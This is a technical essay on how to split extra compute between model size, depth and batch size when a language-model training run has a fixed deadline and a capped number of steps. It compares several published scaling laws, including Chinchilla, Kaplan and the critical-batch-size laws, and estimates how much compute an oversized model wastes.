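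Undertraining also raises the limits, because it reduces the number of steps. At 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20, with the same depth and batch size, the largest feasible model has twice as many parameters and the largest feasible run uses twice as much compute. If depth follows the usual trend, the limit on compute rises by only about 50%. Epoch AI considers this workaround but rejects it, because an undertrained model gets less capability from each unit of compute.

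The 100-day run uses 9 × 10^25 operations, about 200 times less than the lowest of these thresholds. For a run of that size, the model gives no strong reason to expect that a network twice as large would slow each step. The difference between width and depth matters more as a run approaches its shortest efficient step.

### Ten times the parameters

Suppose a run has already reached that point, because the cluster is huge or its network is slow, and the developer wants ten times the parameters. If the model keeps to the usual trend, the number of layers grows by a factor of 10^0.27, or about 1.9, and the width by about 2.3. Each step takes 1.9 times as long, so only 54% as many steps fit before the deadline. With the same batch size, the model trains on only 54% as many tokens.

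If the developer makes the model 3.2 times wider but keeps the same number of layers, all of the original steps still fit with ten times as many chips. The deeper model can use only 5.4 times as many, because the rest of its extra arithmetic has to run in sequence.

The penalty is smaller for a modest increase in model size. Doubling the parameters along the usual trend adds 21% to the depth, so 83% as many steps fit in the same time. If the 100-day run were already taking its shortest possible steps, it would process 14 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion.

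The exponent of 0.27 describes the models that one team chose to train, without testing whether their shapes were the best ones. Other work suggests that depth should grow faster. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues from theory and from fits to existing models that the best ratio of width to depth is constant, which makes depth grow as N^(1/3). *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 shapes of small models and found that the preferred depth grew as N^0.46. Its largest models had only 50 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a model with a trillion, but it shows that the exponent isn't settled.

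| How depth grows | Layers, for ten times the parameters | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant depth | 1.0 times | 100% |
| N^0.27 (trend in Hoffmann and colleagues' models) | 1.9 times | 54% |
| N^(1/3) (Liu and Gore) | 2.2 times | 46% |
| N^0.46 (Sun and colleagues) | 2.9 times | 35% |

If the best depth does grow quickly, the developer faces a harder choice between using that depth, which takes more steps, and keeping the model shallower, and so further from its best shape.

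### What a wide, shallow model costs

Liu and Gore replace the parameter term in the loss law with two terms, one inversely proportional to width and the other to depth. On the original Chinchilla data, they find that the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. The ratio matters little between about 20 and 180, where a suboptimal shape adds less than 5% to the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model.

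A model that starts at a width-to-depth ratio of 64 and grows tenfold in parameters at constant depth ends up at about 200, slightly outside that range. At the best ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. Making the model 3.2 times wider from there cuts the width term to 32% and leaves the depth term unchanged, so their sum falls to 54%. With the best shape, the sum would fall to 46%, so the wide model's parameter term is 17% higher than it would be with that shape.

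That penalty is fairly small. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with 8.6 trillion parameters, ten times the size in the 100-day example, has a parameter term of 0.015, so a 17% penalty adds about 0.003 to the loss. Losing 46% of the steps would raise the token term by about 0.010. By this estimate, a developer at the shortest efficient step should make the model wider. The estimate combines two laws and extends both far beyond their data, so the factor of three or four between the penalties is only rough.

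Holding depth constant works less well a second time, because the depth term never shrinks. After another tenfold increase at the same depth, the parameter term would be 86% above its best value. Eventually the developer has to add layers, which makes each training step take longer.

Experiments that directly varied model shape have reached different conclusions about how much depth helps. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each on 350 billion tokens. For the same compute, the deeper models reached a lower loss and did better on question-answering tests. Of three models with about a billion parameters each, the one with 36 layers did best, followed by those with 18 and 8.

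When McLeish and colleagues measured GPU-hours instead of compute, wider models did better because they ran faster. This supports the idea that width is easier to split across chips. But they split each matrix and the batch across GPUs without using pipeline stages, and they say this setup is probably the reason for the advantage. Wider models might have less of an advantage on a cluster with a good pipeline.

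Inbar and Sernau (2024) also recommended wide models with few layers for speed, based on a formula in the earlier paper *Time Matters*. They trained more than 1,500 small models for three hours each and found that the amount of data copied in memory predicted a model's speed better than the amount of arithmetic did. Each model fitted on one chip and had at most eight layers, so the result applies to single-chip speed and doesn't show how well a large model can be divided across chips.

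Fahim and Karim (2026) go further in *The Depth Delusion*, arguing that too much depth raises the loss even when speed doesn't matter. In their largest comparison, at about 7 billion parameters, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298 and a narrower one with 64 layers reached 2.417. If this is right, making a model wider does no harm and may even help. But a difference of 0.12 is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's results, since both shapes fall within the range where the ratio should barely matter.

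There are good reasons to doubt the larger effect. Fahim and Karim ran each shape only once, and they report the deep model's size as 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another. They also used the same peak learning rate for every shape, which may have disadvantaged the deep models. *Don't be lazy* (2025) used CompleteP, a method for adjusting training settings as width and depth change. With it, even models whose width was only about ten times their number of layers stayed close to compute-optimal.

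The evidence supports making a model somewhat wider than usual when the shortest step is the limit, but not making it extremely shallow. The eight-layer model in *Gemstones* was 320 times as wide as it was deep, and it did worst of its group.

### Why inactive experts don't use many chips

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model can double its total parameters without using many more chips. Each token still passes through the same number of experts, so the arithmetic per token barely changes. Tao and colleagues describe a 1.2-trillion-parameter model that needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token of a dense model with the same total size.

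The extra experts need memory, and the developer may have to add chips to hold them, but the total computation stays the same. If the number of experts doubles and the batch stays the same, each expert receives half as many tokens. A chip that holds one expert then multiplies the same matrix by a smaller slice of the batch and spends a larger share of its time moving data. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the number of experts cancels out, as the number of layers does, so extra experts don't raise the number of chips that a step can use efficiently.

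To give the chips more arithmetic, the developer has to increase the active parameters, either by making each expert wider or by sending each token to more experts. Wider experts work like a wider dense model. Sending each token to more experts requires chips to combine several experts' outputs for each token, possibly over the slower links between servers. An uneven spread of tokens also wastes time, because a step can't finish until the expert with the most tokens has finished. The formula doesn't account for either problem, because it covers only the case where each token goes to one expert and every expert gets the same number of tokens.

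Extra experts could still help indirectly if they raised the critical batch size. In their simulations, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts when each token uses one expert. Going from 8 experts to 32 would then double both the usable batch size and the number of chips. Under this assumption, the point where H100 clusters lose efficiency rises from 2 × 10^28 operations for dense models to 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. They had no measurements to support the square root, so a developer would need to test how large a batch the sparse model can use before buying chips based on it.

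## How to split extra compute when the number of steps is capped

In the 100-day example, the developer used twice as many chips either to double the batch or to double the model. It could also do some of each, for example by making the batch 30% larger and the model 54% larger. The best mixture can be calculated from the compute formula, the loss law and the trade-off curve between steps and tokens.

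### Deriving the rule

Suppose the deadline and the shortest useful step fix the number of steps, S. Training compute is C = 6NBS, so the number of chips fixes the product of the parameter count, N, and the batch size, B. With the same number of chips, a model with 1% more parameters has to use a batch about 1% smaller.

The loss law takes the number of tokens at a small, efficient batch size. A run with a large batch therefore has to enter the law with its effective tokens, which on the trade-off curve are

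Dmin = BS / (1 + B/Bcrit)

The loss is then L = E + a/N^α + b/Dmin^β. The critical batch size may grow with the effective tokens, so we write Bcrit = c · Dmin^m, where c and m come from measurements. If m = 0, the critical batch size is fixed. Bergsma and colleagues, for example, found m = 0.462.

Let r be the batch size divided by the critical batch size. Substituting B = r · c · Dmin^m into the first formula gives

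Dmin^(1 − m) = cS · r/(1 + r)

If r rises by one per cent, r/(1 + r) rises by 1/(1 + r) per cent, so Dmin rises by 1/((1 − m)(1 + r)) per cent. The batch size B rises by one per cent plus m times the rise in Dmin. The rise in Dmin divided by the rise in B is 1/(1 + (1 − m)r), so a batch one per cent larger adds 1/(1 + (1 − m)r) per cent to the effective tokens.

| Batch size | Gain in effective tokens from a 1% larger batch, m = 0 | The same, m = 0.47 |
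|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Bcrit | 0.91% | 0.95% |
| 1 × Bcrit | 0.50% | 0.65% |
| 3 × Bcrit | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| 10 × Bcrit | 0.09% | 0.16% |

At the best mixture, moving one per cent from the batch to the model leaves the loss unchanged. The parameter term shrinks by α per cent of itself, and the token term grows by β per cent of itself times the figure in the table. Setting the two changes equal gives the rule:

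α · a/N^α = (β · b/Dmin^β) / (1 + (1 − m)r)

With a tiny batch, r is close to zero and the rule reduces to the ordinary compute-optimal rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the two sides balance without the divisor. As r grows, the divisor grows and the parameter term has to be smaller relative to the token term, so the model should be larger than usual for its effective tokens.

The rule also covers the loss account, in which the critical batch size depends on the loss. At the best split, a small trade between batch size and model size doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't change the critical batch size either. The developer can therefore set m to 0 and use the critical batch size at the loss the run will reach.

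### Why both the batch and the model usually grow

Using all the extra compute for a larger model doesn't reduce the loss term that depends on the number of training tokens, and using it all for a larger batch gives diminishing returns. With a large enough increase in chips, it is therefore best to raise both the batch size above its critical value and the model size above the usual compute-optimal size.

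Setting r to 1 in the rule gives the point at which the model is large enough for the batch to pass its critical size. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, this happens when the parameter term falls below about 69% of the token term if m is 0.47, or 53% if m is 0. Until then, the model should grow first. In the 100-day run, the parameter term is 0.034 and the token term is 0.039, a ratio of 88%, so a batch at the critical size is already slightly too big for the model.

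The table applies the rule to that run. It compares a critical batch size fixed at 4 million tokens with one that grows as Dmin^0.47 and equals 4 million tokens at 8.6 trillion effective tokens. The "usual size" is the compute-optimal model size when steps are unlimited.

| Chips | Usual size | Best model and batch, fixed critical size | Best model and batch, growing critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
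| 12,000 | 0.96 trillion | 1.5 trillion, 2.4 million tokens | 1.2 trillion, 3.0 million tokens |
| 24,000 | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 trillion, 3.0 million tokens | 1.7 trillion, 4.0 million tokens |
| 120,000 | 3.1 trillion | 6.6 trillion, 5.2 million tokens | 4.5 trillion, 7.6 million tokens |

With twice the chips and a growing critical batch size, the best split is almost exactly to double the model size and keep the batch size the same. The best batch size goes well past critical only with far more chips. At 120,000 chips, it is 1.3 times the critical batch size if the critical size is fixed and 1.6 times if it grows.

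The reducible loss also changes very little near the optimum. Doubling the model at an unchanged batch size lowers it from 0.0726 to 0.0654, and the best mixture in the fixed case would only lower it to 0.0651. Doubling the batch size instead is clearly worse, lowering the loss to 0.0688 in the fixed case and 0.0672 in the growing one. Even small differences in loss like these can correspond to a lot of effective compute.

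To do this for another run, a developer can pick a value of r, then calculate Dmin from S, B from Dmin, and N from the rule. That mixture is best when compute equals 6NBS. Repeating this for several values of r traces the whole path without solving the rule directly.

Far along this path, effective tokens barely grow and only the parameter term can still shrink much. The rule then makes r proportional to N^α, so the best model size grows roughly as C^0.74 and the best batch size as C^0.26. With ten times the chips, the best model would be about 5.5 times larger and the best batch about 1.8 times larger.

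Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, compared batch sizes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model under different limits on the number of steps. With about 8,000 steps, a larger batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss. With 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 GPUs did better. This fits the rule that a large batch is more worthwhile when there are fewer steps. But these runs repeated the same billion tokens many times, and small batches also seem to reduce overfitting to repeated text. That may explain why the larger batch on more GPUs did worse at 32,000 steps, which the trade-off curve for fresh text wouldn't predict. The model size was fixed, so the experiment doesn't test how to divide compute between the batch and the model.

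The rule also makes two assumptions that favour the larger model. The first is that S doesn't depend on N. If the developer adds depth and each step slows down, the best model is smaller than the rule implies. The second is that the additive loss law holds. If extra parameters help less when training text is scarce, as Videau and colleagues' runs suggest, the rule will recommend too large a model. Neither problem would matter much when doubling the size of a wide model, but a tenfold increase calls for more caution.

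### The limit on effective tokens

However large the batch gets, r/(1 + r) stays below 1. The formula for effective tokens therefore has a ceiling:

Dmin < (cS)^(1/(1 − m))

Reaching a lower loss takes more effective tokens, and the minimum number of steps, Smin = Dmin/Bcrit, rises with the number of tokens as long as m is below 1. Once Smin equals the number of steps available, adding more data to each step can't lower the loss further.

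A 90-day run has time for 777,600 steps of ten seconds each, or 7.8 million steps of one second. Min estimates an optimistic step time of about 2.1 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100s, with a batch of 6.3 million tokens. That is a projection from a simulation, but it suggests that one and ten seconds are reasonable cases.

In Bergsma and colleagues' law, c is about 96.5 for sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each step takes ten seconds, cS is 7.5 × 10^7, and raising that to the power 1/0.538 (about 1.86) gives a limit of about 4 × 10^14 effective tokens. If each step takes one second, the limit is about 3 × 10^16.

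Running ten times as many steps raises the limit by a factor of 72, because a longer run also has a larger critical batch size. If the critical batch size were fixed, the limit would rise only tenfold.

No run would get very close to these limits. A run reaches only 28% of the maximum effective tokens at the critical batch size, 59% at three times that size, and 84% at ten times, where it must process eleven tokens for every effective one.

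The limits are also extrapolated far beyond the data. The comparisons of batch sizes stop at 140 billion tokens, while the ten-second limit is around 3,000 times that and the one-second limit over 200,000 times. Bergsma and colleagues calculated critical batch sizes only for losses within, or very near, the range of their runs, because their fitted curves of loss against tokens became unreliable outside it. The ten-second limit also implies a critical batch size of 560 million tokens, but their sweep at 610 million parameters stopped at 16.5 million.

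Two runs by Bergsma and colleagues provide a limited check of the law on a model larger than any in the full procedure. They trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model once on 23 tokens per parameter and once on 30 with a batch twice as large. The losses were almost equal, at 2.1688 and 2.1695. Treating them as equal gives a critical batch size of 4,610 sequences at about 53 billion effective tokens, while the law gives about 4,250. The agreement is good, but an estimate from two runs is sensitive to small errors in the loss.

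The ten-second limit is also more sensitive to small changes in the exponent than the critical batch size is. An exponent of 0.526, near the top of Bergsma and colleagues' refitted range, would make the limit three times higher, about 1.3 × 10^15, if the law gave the same critical batch size at 140 billion tokens. The limit would change far more if the critical batch size stopped growing.

| Critical batch size | Limit with ten-second steps | Limit with one-second steps |
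|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues' law | 4 × 10^14 tokens | 3 × 10^16 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues' law, converted | 1 × 10^15 tokens | 8 × 10^16 tokens |
| Plateau at 17 million tokens (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^13 tokens | 1.3 × 10^14 tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues' formula at a loss of 1.82 | 9 × 10^12 tokens | 9 × 10^13 tokens |

The last row uses the loss floor of the corrected Chinchilla law, which caps the critical batch size at about 12 million tokens.

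These differences determine whether a developer needs to think about the step limit at all. Suppose each step takes ten seconds and the developer always uses the best combination of batch size and model size. Under Bergsma and colleagues' law, the batch reaches its critical size only at about 4 × 10^28 operations, with 28 trillion parameters and 240 trillion tokens processed. The developer might well run out of fresh text first. If the critical batch size levels off at 17 million tokens, the batch reaches it at about 2 × 10^26 operations and 2.8 trillion parameters, which is only a little over twice the compute of the 100-day run.

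Under Bergsma and colleagues' law, a developer whose training steps take one second each would reach that point at about 3 × 10^32 operations. Epoch AI expects data movement to slow clusters at a hundredth of that scale, even if the critical batch size grows quickly. If both are right, data movement would limit the developer before the number of steps does.

### Kaplan's law in steps

Kaplan and colleagues had already written a loss law in terms of steps in 2020. They fitted the training curves of their models with

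L = (6.5 × 10^13/N)^0.077 + (2,100/Smin)^0.76

On the trade-off curve, Smin is S/(1 + Bcrit/B). With S fixed, a larger batch brings Smin closer to S but can't raise it above S, so this law also limits the gain from increasing the batch size.

The ceiling hardly matters because the step term is small. For a trillion-parameter model trained for 777,600 steps at the critical batch size, the step term is 0.019 and the parameter term is 1.38. An unlimited batch would lower the loss by 0.008, while doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.072. Based on these numbers, a developer with surplus chips should use nearly all of them to train a larger model.

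Kaplan and colleagues also asked how a developer should split extra compute with no cap on steps. They replaced S with C/(6NB), set B to the critical batch size at the final loss, and found the N with the lowest loss, where the step term is only about a tenth of the parameter term. When they checked this against their runs, the best model size grew as C^0.73, the batch size as C^0.24 and the number of steps as C^0.03. A thousand times the compute would need only 23% more steps, and they noted that the true exponent for steps could be zero. If that were right, a cap on steps would matter very little.

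Hoffmann and colleagues overturned this result two years later with a rule that makes tokens (D) grow roughly as the square root of compute (C). If the critical batch size grows as D^0.47, the number of steps must grow as about C^0.27. Using a thousand times the compute then takes more than six times as many steps, so a developer with a fixed deadline will eventually reach the cap on steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two main reasons why their recommendation differed from Kaplan and colleagues'. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate on the same schedule for runs of every length, and used losses measured partway through. A model stopped early on a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned for that length, so these losses made short training look less effective than it was. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while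 most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of each recommended size with 10^21 operations, theirs did clearly better.

The corrected Chinchilla law and Kaplan's law give similar estimates of the effect of steps. Since Smin = Dmin/Bcrit, we can use Bergsma and colleagues' law for Bcrit to rewrite the Chinchilla law's token term in steps. The term then falls as Smin^(−0.68), close to Kaplan's Smin^(−0.76). For 777,600 steps and an unlimited batch, the rewritten term is 0.009 and Kaplan's is 0.011, even though the data and methods were quite different.

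The two laws disagree about how much adding parameters helps. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, doubling a trillion-parameter model lowers the loss by about 0.007, a tenth of what Kaplan's law predicts. Kaplan's law has no minimum loss set by the unpredictability of text, so its parameter term accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss, and the law still predicts large gains from adding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this couldn't continue. They calculated that their laws would contradict each other around a trillion parameters and 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. The 100-day run uses about 100 times that much compute.

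Kaplan and colleagues' older scaling law still gives sensible answers for small departures from the compute-optimal model size. They calculated that a model 2.2 times larger than optimal reaches the same loss in 45% fewer steps, with 20% more compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the same increase in size takes 46% fewer tokens and 19% more compute. Steps also fall by 46% if the batch size stays efficient, but by only about 28% if the critical batch size shrinks with the number of training tokens, D, as D^0.47. Kaplan and colleagues warned against using their formula for very large models, because it fails early in training.

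Kaplan's exponents for model and batch size, 0.73 and 0.24, are also very close to the 0.74 and 0.26 that the rule gives for a run far past its critical batch size. The match is partly a coincidence, because Kaplan's analysis keeps the batch at the critical size, which grows as the loss falls, while the batch in a step-capped run outgrows it. Still, Kaplan's split is roughly right for a developer who has many chips but can take only a limited number of steps, even though it turned out to be wrong for developers with plenty of time.

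### Separate terms for batch size and steps

Schaipp's law avoids the critical batch size altogether. It adds separate terms for the model, the batch and the steps:

L = E + a/N^α + f/B^φ + g/S^γ

With S fixed, the last term is constant, so adding chips can't reduce it. The best split between model size and batch size satisfies α · a/N^α = φ · f/B^φ. The best model size then grows as C^(φ/(α + φ)) and the best batch size as C^(α/(α + φ)).

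This is simpler than the rule with r, and it would be convenient if the fitted exponents were reliable. Schaipp fitted the law to two collections of training runs, one published by Li and colleagues and one from the OpenEuroLLM initiative, both covering models of roughly 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The last two rows of the table follow from the fitted exponents.

| | Li and colleagues' runs | OpenEuroLLM runs |
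|---|---|---|
| Loss floor, E | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Model exponent, α | 0.132 | 0.292 |
| Batch exponent, φ | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| Step exponent, γ | 0.182 | 0.156 |
| Best model for ten times the chips | 3.3 times larger | 1.6 times larger |
| Best batch for ten times the chips | 3.1 times larger | 6.4 times larger |

On one collection, a developer should divide the extra compute about evenly between the model and the batch. On the other, most of it should go to the batch. Neither agrees with the mixture of a 5.2-fold larger model and a 1.9-fold larger batch that the rule gives for the 100-day run with a growing critical size. (That run starts a little away from its best mixture, but correcting for this changes the answer only slightly.)

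The estimated scaling depends on the form of the loss law as well as on the runs used. When Schaipp fitted an ordinary loss law to Li and colleagues' runs at their best batch sizes, the compute-optimal model size grew as C^0.67, compared with C^0.37 under the three-term law. An E of zero is also impossible for real text, and the other terms have to compensate for the missing loss floor, which probably distorts their exponents. Schaipp suggests that differences in training setup explain some of the disagreement between the two collections, and cautions against using the law to choose between parameters and tokens.

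The law isn't accurate enough to decide between a larger model and a larger batch. Its predictions differ from the measured losses by 0.013 to 0.016 on average, while in the 100-day example, choosing the larger model over the larger batch changes the loss by less than 0.004.

The law is more dependable for batch size. Even with only two batch sizes for each combination of model and token count, it recovers nearly the same best batch size as a full search, using 28% as many training runs. Schaipp used a more accurate two-stage fit and found that the largest batch size that wastes no more than about 5% of compute is roughly four times the smallest.

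## How much loss the larger model gives up

By the corrected Chinchilla law, doubling the model in the 100-day example uses 12,000 more chips and lowers the total loss from 1.890 to 1.883. The drop is small, but a compute-optimal run with a loss of 1.890 would only reach 1.881 by doubling its compute, so the larger model gets most of the available gain. Converting losses into effective compute makes it easier to see how much a larger model gives up.

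### Converting loss into effective compute

The corrected law, fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. In a compute-optimal run, α times the parameter term equals β times the token term, so the parameter term makes up β/(α + β), or 51.3%, of the reducible loss, and the token term the other 48.7%.

As compute grows, the best N grows as C^0.513, and the parameter term falls as N^(−0.3478). Multiplying the exponents gives C^(−0.178). The token term falls at the same rate, so for compute-optimal runs

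reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.178)

Effective compute is proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power −5.61, so a run whose reducible loss is 1% higher than it could be loses about 5% of its effective compute.

### An oversized model at the same compute

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute and trains a model x times the optimal size on 1/x of the optimal tokens. Compared with the best run, the reducible loss is

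0.513 · x^(−0.3478) + 0.487 · x^0.3658

With the same compute, a model twice the optimal size has a reducible loss 0.403 + 0.628 = 1.031 times that of the compute-optimal model, or 3.1% higher. Raising 1.031 to the power 5.61 gives 1.19, so the run uses 1.19 times as much compute as a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss.

| Model size, relative to the optimum | Tokens per parameter | Increase in reducible loss | Factor of compute wasted | Effective compute, as a share of compute used |
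|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 3% | 1.19 | 84% |
| 4 times | 1.25 | 13% | 1.94 | 51% |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 36% | 5.65 | 18% |

Small errors in model size matter little because, near the optimum, the benefit of more parameters nearly offsets the harm of training on fewer tokens. The formula doesn't include total compute, so if the law holds, a model twice the optimal size wastes the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a huge one.

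### More parameters on the same tokens

The developer with surplus chips is in a better position than this, because the extra parameters don't take compute away from the existing tokens. Starting from a compute-optimal run, suppose the developer uses k times the compute and spends all of the increase on parameters. The reducible loss, relative to the original run, becomes

0.513 · k^(−0.3478) + 0.487

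With ten times the compute, the sum is 0.230 + 0.487 = 0.718 after rounding. Raising 0.718 to the power −5.61 gives 6.4, so the run reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal run with 6.4 times the original compute.

| Compute used | Model size, relative to the optimum for that compute | Effective compute gained | Share of the compute that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 96% |
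| 10 times | 3.1 times | 6.4 times | 64% |
| 100 times | 9.4 times | 19 times | 19% |
| 1,000 times | 29 times | 34 times | 3% |
| Unlimited | – | 56 times | – |

A tenfold larger model is only 3.1 times too large here because the best model for ten times the compute would itself be 3.3 times larger. But the token term doesn't shrink as the model grows, so even an infinitely large model would have 48.7% of the original reducible loss. This limits the effective compute to 56 times the original. Going from 10 to 100 times the compute triples the effective compute, but going from 100 to 1,000 times less than doubles it.

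The 100-day run gains a little less because it starts undertrained, at ten effective tokens per parameter. Doubling the model's size raises the run's effective compute by a factor of 1.8. Doubling the batch size instead would raise it by a factor of 1.4 if the critical batch size is fixed, or 1.5 if it grows with tokens. Using ten times the chips entirely for more parameters raises effective compute by a factor of 5.3, and splitting the increase between the model and the batch would raise it somewhat more.

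### What real training runs show

The best direct evidence comes from equal-compute curves covering 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues produced these curves and fitted a parabola to each, plotting loss against the logarithm of model size. A parabola is nearly flat at the bottom and steepens on both sides, which matches the pattern in the first table.

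"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared Kaplan's recommended model size with its own at 10^21 operations. Kaplan's larger model, with 4.74 billion parameters, had a higher loss than the 2.80-billion-parameter model. But the corrected law predicts a difference of only 0.009, equivalent to about 10% of the compute. A visible gap between two training curves can therefore mean that a fairly small share of the compute was wasted.

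Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, turned Hoffmann's curves into a simple formula for the penalty. They read points off the published plot at three levels of compute, fitted a curve and checked it against a fourth level. With τ as the number of tokens per parameter, the fractional increase in total loss is

0.023 · (ln √(20/τ))²

The model is √(20/τ) times the optimal size, so the formula gives a loss increase of 1.1% at twice the optimal size, 4.4% at four times and 12% at ten times. Dey and colleagues also fitted a law for how the loss of their compute-optimal models falls with compute. At 10^21 operations, that law converts the percentages to waste factors of about 1.2, 2.2 and 8.2. The factor for a doubling is close to the one in the first table, but the factor for a tenfold increase is higher.

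Dey and colleagues were surprised that the same percentages fitted every level of compute. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts that the percentages fall as compute grows, because the reducible part of the loss shrinks. Under this law, a model twice the optimal size should have a total loss 1.2% higher at 6 × 10^18 operations, but only 0.6% higher at 3 × 10^21. If the percentages stayed constant instead, oversizing would waste a growing share of compute as runs got larger.

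The training runs in Cerebras-GPT don't establish how much loss a larger, undertrained model gives up. The paper trained models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, plus some small ones at nearby ratios. Losses were stable between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and most of the differences were within the run-to-run variation of about 0.35%. The undertrained side of the paper's curve comes almost entirely from Hoffmann et al.'s data.

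Gopher and Chinchilla allow a test at a much larger scale. Gopher was about four times too large for its compute, and by the corrected law it wasted about half of that compute. The law predicts that Gopher's loss would be 1.3% above Chinchilla's, while the formula from *Cerebras-GPT* predicts 4.9%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for Chinchilla. Gopher's loss was therefore 4% higher, which is closer to the *Cerebras-GPT* prediction. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

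But Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size. Chinchilla used AdamW, which did better than Gopher's Adam in smaller tests, and a slightly different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It also trained on four times as much text, so it may have seen more of the test material. The comparison is good evidence that a model four times too large is clearly worse, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a waste factor of 2 from one of 3.

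### Kaplan's penalty at equal loss

Kaplan and colleagues instead held the loss fixed and calculated how much extra compute a model 2.2 times the best size needs to reach it. By the same formula, a model 0.6 times the best size also needs no more than 20% extra compute. Both figures come from their fitted law, so they aren't separate measurements.

The corrected Chinchilla law agrees closely with Kaplan's, even for much larger models.

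| Model size, relative to the cheapest for that loss | Extra compute, Kaplan | Extra compute, corrected Chinchilla | Steps saved, Kaplan | Tokens saved, corrected Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 20% | 19% | 45% | 46% |
| 4 times | 61% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times | 184% | 187% | 72% | 71% |

These penalties look milder than the ones at equal compute because they use a different baseline. A model four times the optimal size for its compute reaches a worse loss than the optimal model would, and a smaller run could have reached that loss with less compute. The model is 5.6 times the optimal size for that loss, but the waste factor is 1.94 with either baseline.

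The agreement is encouraging because the two laws were fitted to different text and mostly different model sizes, and only one of them has a loss floor. But they eventually diverge as the model grows. Under the corrected law, an infinitely large model would still need 14% of the tokens, while under Kaplan's formula it would need only 4% of the steps.

### How reliable the law is at extreme ratios

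Several rows in the tables lie outside the range where the corrected law works. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. A model ten times larger than optimal at equal compute has 0.2 tokens per parameter. A run with 100 times the compute and the same number of tokens also has 0.2, and one with 1,000 times the compute has 0.02.

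Refitting the law with those five runs included raised β from 0.37 to 0.45 and made it much less certain. With the higher β, the waste factor for a model ten times too large rises from 5.65 to about 7.5. Even the higher factor may understate the problem in those runs, because the fitting method gives little weight to points far from the curve.

Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain the high losses, but the runs may have been too short. At about 10^19 operations, the compute of those five runs, a model with 0.4 tokens per parameter has about 2 billion parameters and 800 million tokens. Training it would take only 1,600 steps with batches of half a million tokens, the size Hoffmann and colleagues used in their comparison at 10^21 operations. The 100-day run has 4.3 million steps, so a much larger version of it might not have the same problem at the same ratio.

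The additive form of the law is a more serious concern. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, which changes the fitted α and β and therefore the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on k directly, because two runs with the same loss have the same sum inside the brackets whatever k is.

Their results let readers compare both forms on the same training runs. SK-Grid is their own collection of 134 runs, and Farseer is an earlier public collection of 404. The figures below follow from the fitted exponents.

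| Fit | Waste, 4 times too large | Waste, 10 times too large | Gain from 10 times the compute, same tokens | Gain from 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Chinchilla | 1.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 19 | 56 |
| SK-Grid, additive law | 1.8 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 19 | 54 |
| SK-Grid, with k | 3.0 | 13 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Farseer, additive law | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 25 | 150 |
| Farseer, with k | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 23 | 93 |

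On SK-Grid, changing only the form of the law cuts the limit from 54 times the original compute to 6 times. A developer who relied on the additive law might use 100 times the compute expecting a 19-fold gain and get less than a 6-fold gain.

The lower figure deserves some weight. On held-out SK-Grid runs with more parameters and more tokens than any used in the fit, the additive law's predictions were off by 5.2% on average, and those of the law with k by 0.7%. Videau and colleagues also set the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of parameters and tokens, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues used rules of thumb for the batch size and, as Schaipp points out, didn't study its effect on the law.

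On Farseer, though, the two forms had similar errors on the largest held-out runs (2.5% and 2.3%), and the original Chinchilla data are also close to additive. The pessimistic limit therefore depends on one collection of fairly small models. Videau and colleagues add that none of their runs is large enough to distinguish the loss floor from a term that shrinks very slowly. On SK-Grid, the fitted floor drops from 1.75 to 1.14 when k is free. Effective compute depends on the distance to that floor, so this uncertainty matters more for frontier models.

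Uncertainty in the exponents has little effect on the results for small departures from the compute-optimal size, but a large effect for large ones. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.02 for both α and β. Raising or lowering each by that much, in any combination, keeps the gain from ten times the compute between 6.2 and 6.7, but the limit varies from 41 to 81.

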